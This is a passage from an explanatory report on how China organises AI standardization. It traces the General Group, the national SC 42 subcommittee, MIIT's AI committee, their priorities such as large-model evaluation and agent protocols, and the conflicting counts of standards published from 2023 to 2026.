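China hosted the first plenary meeting of ISO/IEC SC 42 three months after the launch. *Outcomes of inaugural plenary meeting* (Cassagnes, 2018) dates the subcommittee's founding to November 2017, a month later than CESI does. The dates differ because JTC 1 voted for SC 42 at its plenary in Vladivostok before the management boards of ISO and IEC considered the proposal in November, according to the history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1.

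The General Group had no seat at the Beijing meeting because countries take part in ISO through a national standards body, which for China is SAC. It is unknown how much the group helped the Chinese delegates prepare.

One of the Chinese proposals, on representing and compressing neural networks, can be traced in later records. CESI had listed the subject in its January white paper. By 2020 a national project on it was under way with a 2019 project number, as Luna Zhao (2020) noted for SESEC. The project began with convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists two further parts as drafts, one for large pre-trained models and one for graph neural networks. Planning preceded drafting, as the founders intended, but CESI had made the plan before the General Group existed.

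### A subcommittee to write the standards

SAC approved China's SC 42 on 18 March 2020, according to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a set of slides for the General Group's 2025 plenary. Zhao dated the founding to April. The subcommittee held its first meeting in Beijing on 6 August, with more than 70 experts attending in person and 300 online. SESEC wrote that the meeting set up a "general working group", which was almost certainly the subcommittee's working group on foundations and unrelated to the General Group.

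CESI runs the secretariats of both the General Group and the subcommittee. The General Group plans and coordinates, while the subcommittee writes and revises national standards on AI foundations, technologies, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications.

The subcommittee started slowly. In 2020 Zhao listed four projects, all with 2019 project numbers, on terminology, knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things), neural networks and computing resources for AI platforms. The standards on knowledge graphs and computing resources came out in 2022, although the State Council had set 2020 as the date for "initial" AI standards. By December 2023 the subcommittee had published only five national standards, with 11 more in development.

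The General Group's membership grew much faster than its output. Membership rose from 48 experts and 173 institutions to 62 experts and 602 member companies by July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). The group added 12 working groups in 2024, ten of them for particular industries.

### The guidelines of 2020 and 2024

In 2020 SAC and four other agencies issued guidelines for a national AI standards system. The guidelines made official a structure much like the one CESI had proposed in 2018, but with eight parts instead of six because two had been split. The platform layer became one part for supporting technologies, such as cloud computing and sensors, and another for chips and basic software. Key technologies became one part for general methods, such as machine learning, and another for fields such as speech and vision. Ethics remained a separate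 branch alongside security and privacy.

The General Group's main planning duty was to design this system, but the agencies issued the guidelines in their own names. CESI said in 2021 that it had led the work on the system, with support from the group's members.

Large models soon made the 2020 structure out of date. SESEC reports that China's SC 42 supported MIIT in preparing a revision in 2023. Wu Wenjun, a deputy head of the General Group since 2018, attended the subcommittee's plenary that December, but SESEC doesn't credit his group with a role in the revision. So by then the division between a body that plans and a body that drafts had blurred. CESI ran both secretariats, so the same staff may have done the work under either name.

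MIIT and three other agencies issued the resulting *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* in 2024. Large models, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) each became a branch of the system. The guidelines also added a part on manufacturing and replaced "ethics" with "governance" as a branch title. The agencies wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, more than 1,000 companies using the standards, and Chinese participation in more than 20 international standards.

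SAC kept some decisions about the division of work for itself. If it judged that a proposal mainly concerned the use of AI in an industry, the proposal could become an industry standard but not a national one. This affected the subcommittee's computer vision group most, according to its secretariat.

### Papers on ethics

Chinese writers credit the General Group with a 2019 report on the ethical risks of AI and a 2023 guide to standards for AI ethics governance. The credit for the guide is uncertain because SESEC lists it among the research papers of China's SC 42. SESEC also says the subcommittee prepared a white paper on the same subject, perhaps the same document, for the Ministry of Science and Technology.

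None of these papers is a standard, so companies cannot be certified against them. Standards for certification took longer. In October 2025, SAC published GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. An assessor scores the organisation in six areas, from planning to review, and gives it a grade between "initial" and "optimization". The risks include algorithmic discrimination, invasion of privacy and deepfakes. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) traces the text to a Chinese risk management standard, an ISO/IEC standard on AI risk and a safety framework from TC 260. The standard comes from TC 28's side and builds on TC 260's work, a kind of link between committees that CESI had found missing in 2018. SESEC does not say that the General Group arranged it.

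### MIIT's own committee

MIIT/TC1, the AI committee that MIIT created in December 2024, writes industry standards. It has 41 members, and its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another research institute under the ministry.

TC 28 and MIIT/TC1 work on many of the same subjects. CESI's 2025 slides list machine learning, computer vision, speech, large models, embodied intelligence and agents for both. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes a forthcoming industry standard for testing embodied intelligence. CAICT had already used it as a basis for tests in nine real-world scenarios, which six companies completed. In 2026 a TC 28 working group was drafting its own performance requirements and test methods for embodied intelligence. A robot maker could therefore face two sets of tests, much as fingerprint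 reader makers did in 2018.

There are some safeguards against contradictory standards. CESI, which runs the General Group's secretariat, is a vice-chair of MIIT/TC1 and can see the committee's drafts early. The rule against industry standards where a national one exists also limits open contradictions. MIIT/TC1 coordinates early reviews of standards with the AI committee of the China Communications Standards Association, its chairman, Wen Ku, said at a meeting covered in SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications*.

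On balance, the new committee makes the General Group's work harder. SAC can settle a dispute between TC 28 and TC 260 because it manages both, but MIIT/TC1 answers to the ministry. Two parts of the government would have to negotiate a dispute involving MIIT/TC1, and the General Group can only propose a settlement. Much of the work is also outside the national track. In July 2025, the General Group counted 127 industry standards for AI in development in China and only 20 national ones, though some of the 127 come from China's SC 42.

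### The plenary of July 2025

The General Group met in Beijing on 8 July 2025, at the start of an AI standards week that drew more than 600 people. Yang Xudong, the president of CESI, presented the group's work report. His slides assign subjects to 13 Chinese standards bodies, including new committees for data and integrated circuits and older ones for coal, steel, finance and medical devices. For instance, TC 28 is assigned unified software interfaces for AI chips, and the integrated circuits committee is assigned requirements for the chips themselves. The slides are the most detailed public evidence of the General Group's duty to divide the work.

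CESI had also asked industry and researchers which standards they needed, and had collected 187 requests by January 2025. In March it brought together 12 technical committees and 13 large state-owned companies to discuss the requests. Yang planned "technical task groups" under the General Group to study new subjects.

The General Group chose five priorities:

- **Computing power benchmarks** measure how well chips and servers run AI.
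- **Large model evaluation** gives buyers common tests of a model's abilities.
- **A guide to selecting and using large models** takes a company from defining its needs to choosing, adapting, testing and installing a model.
- **Embodied intelligence** standards cover the structure of robot systems, the quality of their training data and a five-level scale of intelligence.
- **Agent protocols** set out how AI agents find each other and exchange information.

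Commercial stakes were highest in evaluation. CESI had built its own test suite, LMBench, and used it to produce a "whitelist" of general models after testing language models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile. It was also helping state-owned companies such as Sinopec and State Grid choose models. CESI therefore hosts the planning body, helps write the test standards, runs tests and advises customers. This speeds up adoption, but a company with a poor score has reason to ask who oversees CESI's testing.

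The concern with agents was dependence on foreign designs. CESI compared Anthropic's MCP, a protocol that connects an agent to tools and data, with Google's A2A, which connects agents to each other. It proposed a set of Chinese protocol standards to ensure the industry's "safety and controllability".

The report listed AI safety governance as an area of future work but not as one of the five priorities. But CESI said in the slides that it was developing 21 national standards on safety and governance, compared with one planned standard in that branch in 2018.

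### Different totals in the same week

Yang reported 27 published national standards for AI and 20 in development, along with 25 published industry standards. At the subcommittee's plenary on the same day, Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, reported 83 national and 53 industry standards. SESEC also gives a total of 43 published standards and 87 in development from the subcommittee's working groups.

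| Date | Count | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | China's SC 42 | 5 national | 11 national |
| July 2025 | General Group's report | 27 national, 25 industry | 20 national, 127 industry |
| July 2025 | Fan, subcommittee plenary | 83 national, 53 industry | not given |
| July 2025 | Subcommittee's working groups | 43, type not given | 87, type not given |

SESEC published all three July totals without explaining why they differ. Fan probably used a broader definition of an AI standard, since he described a system that included computing infrastructure and AI products. The definition greatly affects the total, as it did with CESI's very broad list of 2018.

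The 43 standards may include several types. The working group on chips, for example, reported five national standards, four association standards and one international standard. The number of working groups is also in doubt, because SESEC refers to "all 17" in one account and to 27 in the other.

Yang counts 20 in development, but his own slides name at least 27 numbered national projects under way. Of these, 23 have a "Z" in their numbers, which marks them as GB/Z, the national guidance documents that SAC uses when a technology is too immature for a full standard. Yang's total may exclude these documents, while the working groups' 87 may include them. Whatever the cause, the difference between these totals is not a reliable measure of growth.

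### The General Group and Chinese AI standards in 2026

The General Group is hard to find in the public record after July 2025. China's SC 42 held a second standards week in December, where officials from MIIT and CESI spoke, according to SESEC. The General Group does not appear in that account or in SESEC's reports on CESI's April 2026 symposium on international standards and TC 28's standards week in May and June. This is weak evidence that the group has stopped working, because it appears only in Wu's title in SESEC's report on December 2023, yet it held a plenary a year and a half later.

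The General Group's priorities, at least, survived. SESEC (2026) lists the same five for China's SC 42 and reports that the subcommittee took them, with a few additions, to its December meeting. Two of the five had produced results by mid-2026. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes a published series on connecting AI agents (GB/Z 185-2026) and a new TC 28 working group on embodied intelligence with four drafts. Because the General Group and SC 42 named the same priorities, it isn't possible to say which body deserves credit for these results.

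Many of the new texts are guidance documents, labelled GB/Z. At an April 2026 workshop on AI chips and computing, seven of the ten drafts were of this type. One of them, a common programming model for different makers' chips, drew overwhelming criticism because many large chip producers could not meet its requirements. GB/Z documents are not binding, but SESEC now advises foreign companies to take them seriously because they increasingly lead to formal standards and may later affect market access.

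In August of that year, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said that China had developed nearly 200 "key" AI standards (李, 2026, *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准*). 李's report does not break the figure down into national and industry standards, so it can't be used to determine which of the 2025 counts was right.

In November Sun Wei, a standards official at the State Administration for Market Regulation, said China was leading 78 international AI standards at ISO and IEC. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026) divides these into 29 on common foundations and 49 on uses in particular industries. The total includes both finished standards and work in progress. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) lists, for example, a published standard on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance and a smart city standard that had only been formally approved as a project. The same article reports that officials are having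 a separate set of 78 Chinese national standards translated into 12 languages.

In the last detailed count of ISO/IEC SC 42's own standards, from July 2025, CESI credited China with leading nine of 81, compared with eight for the United States and 31 for the EU. Six of China's nine had been published. China's total was up from six projects at the end of 2023, when the Chinese secretariat planned to remove 42 of its 85 registered experts for inactivity. The jump from nine to 78 comes mostly from also counting industry standards from other ISO and IEC committees.

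A count of standards also doesn't show how much each one matters. Fan said in November 2026 that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality for machine learning, as an important technical reference for assessing AI systems' compliance. Sun credited the international work to leading companies, research institutions and 15 technical bodies. Neither news report mentions the General Group.
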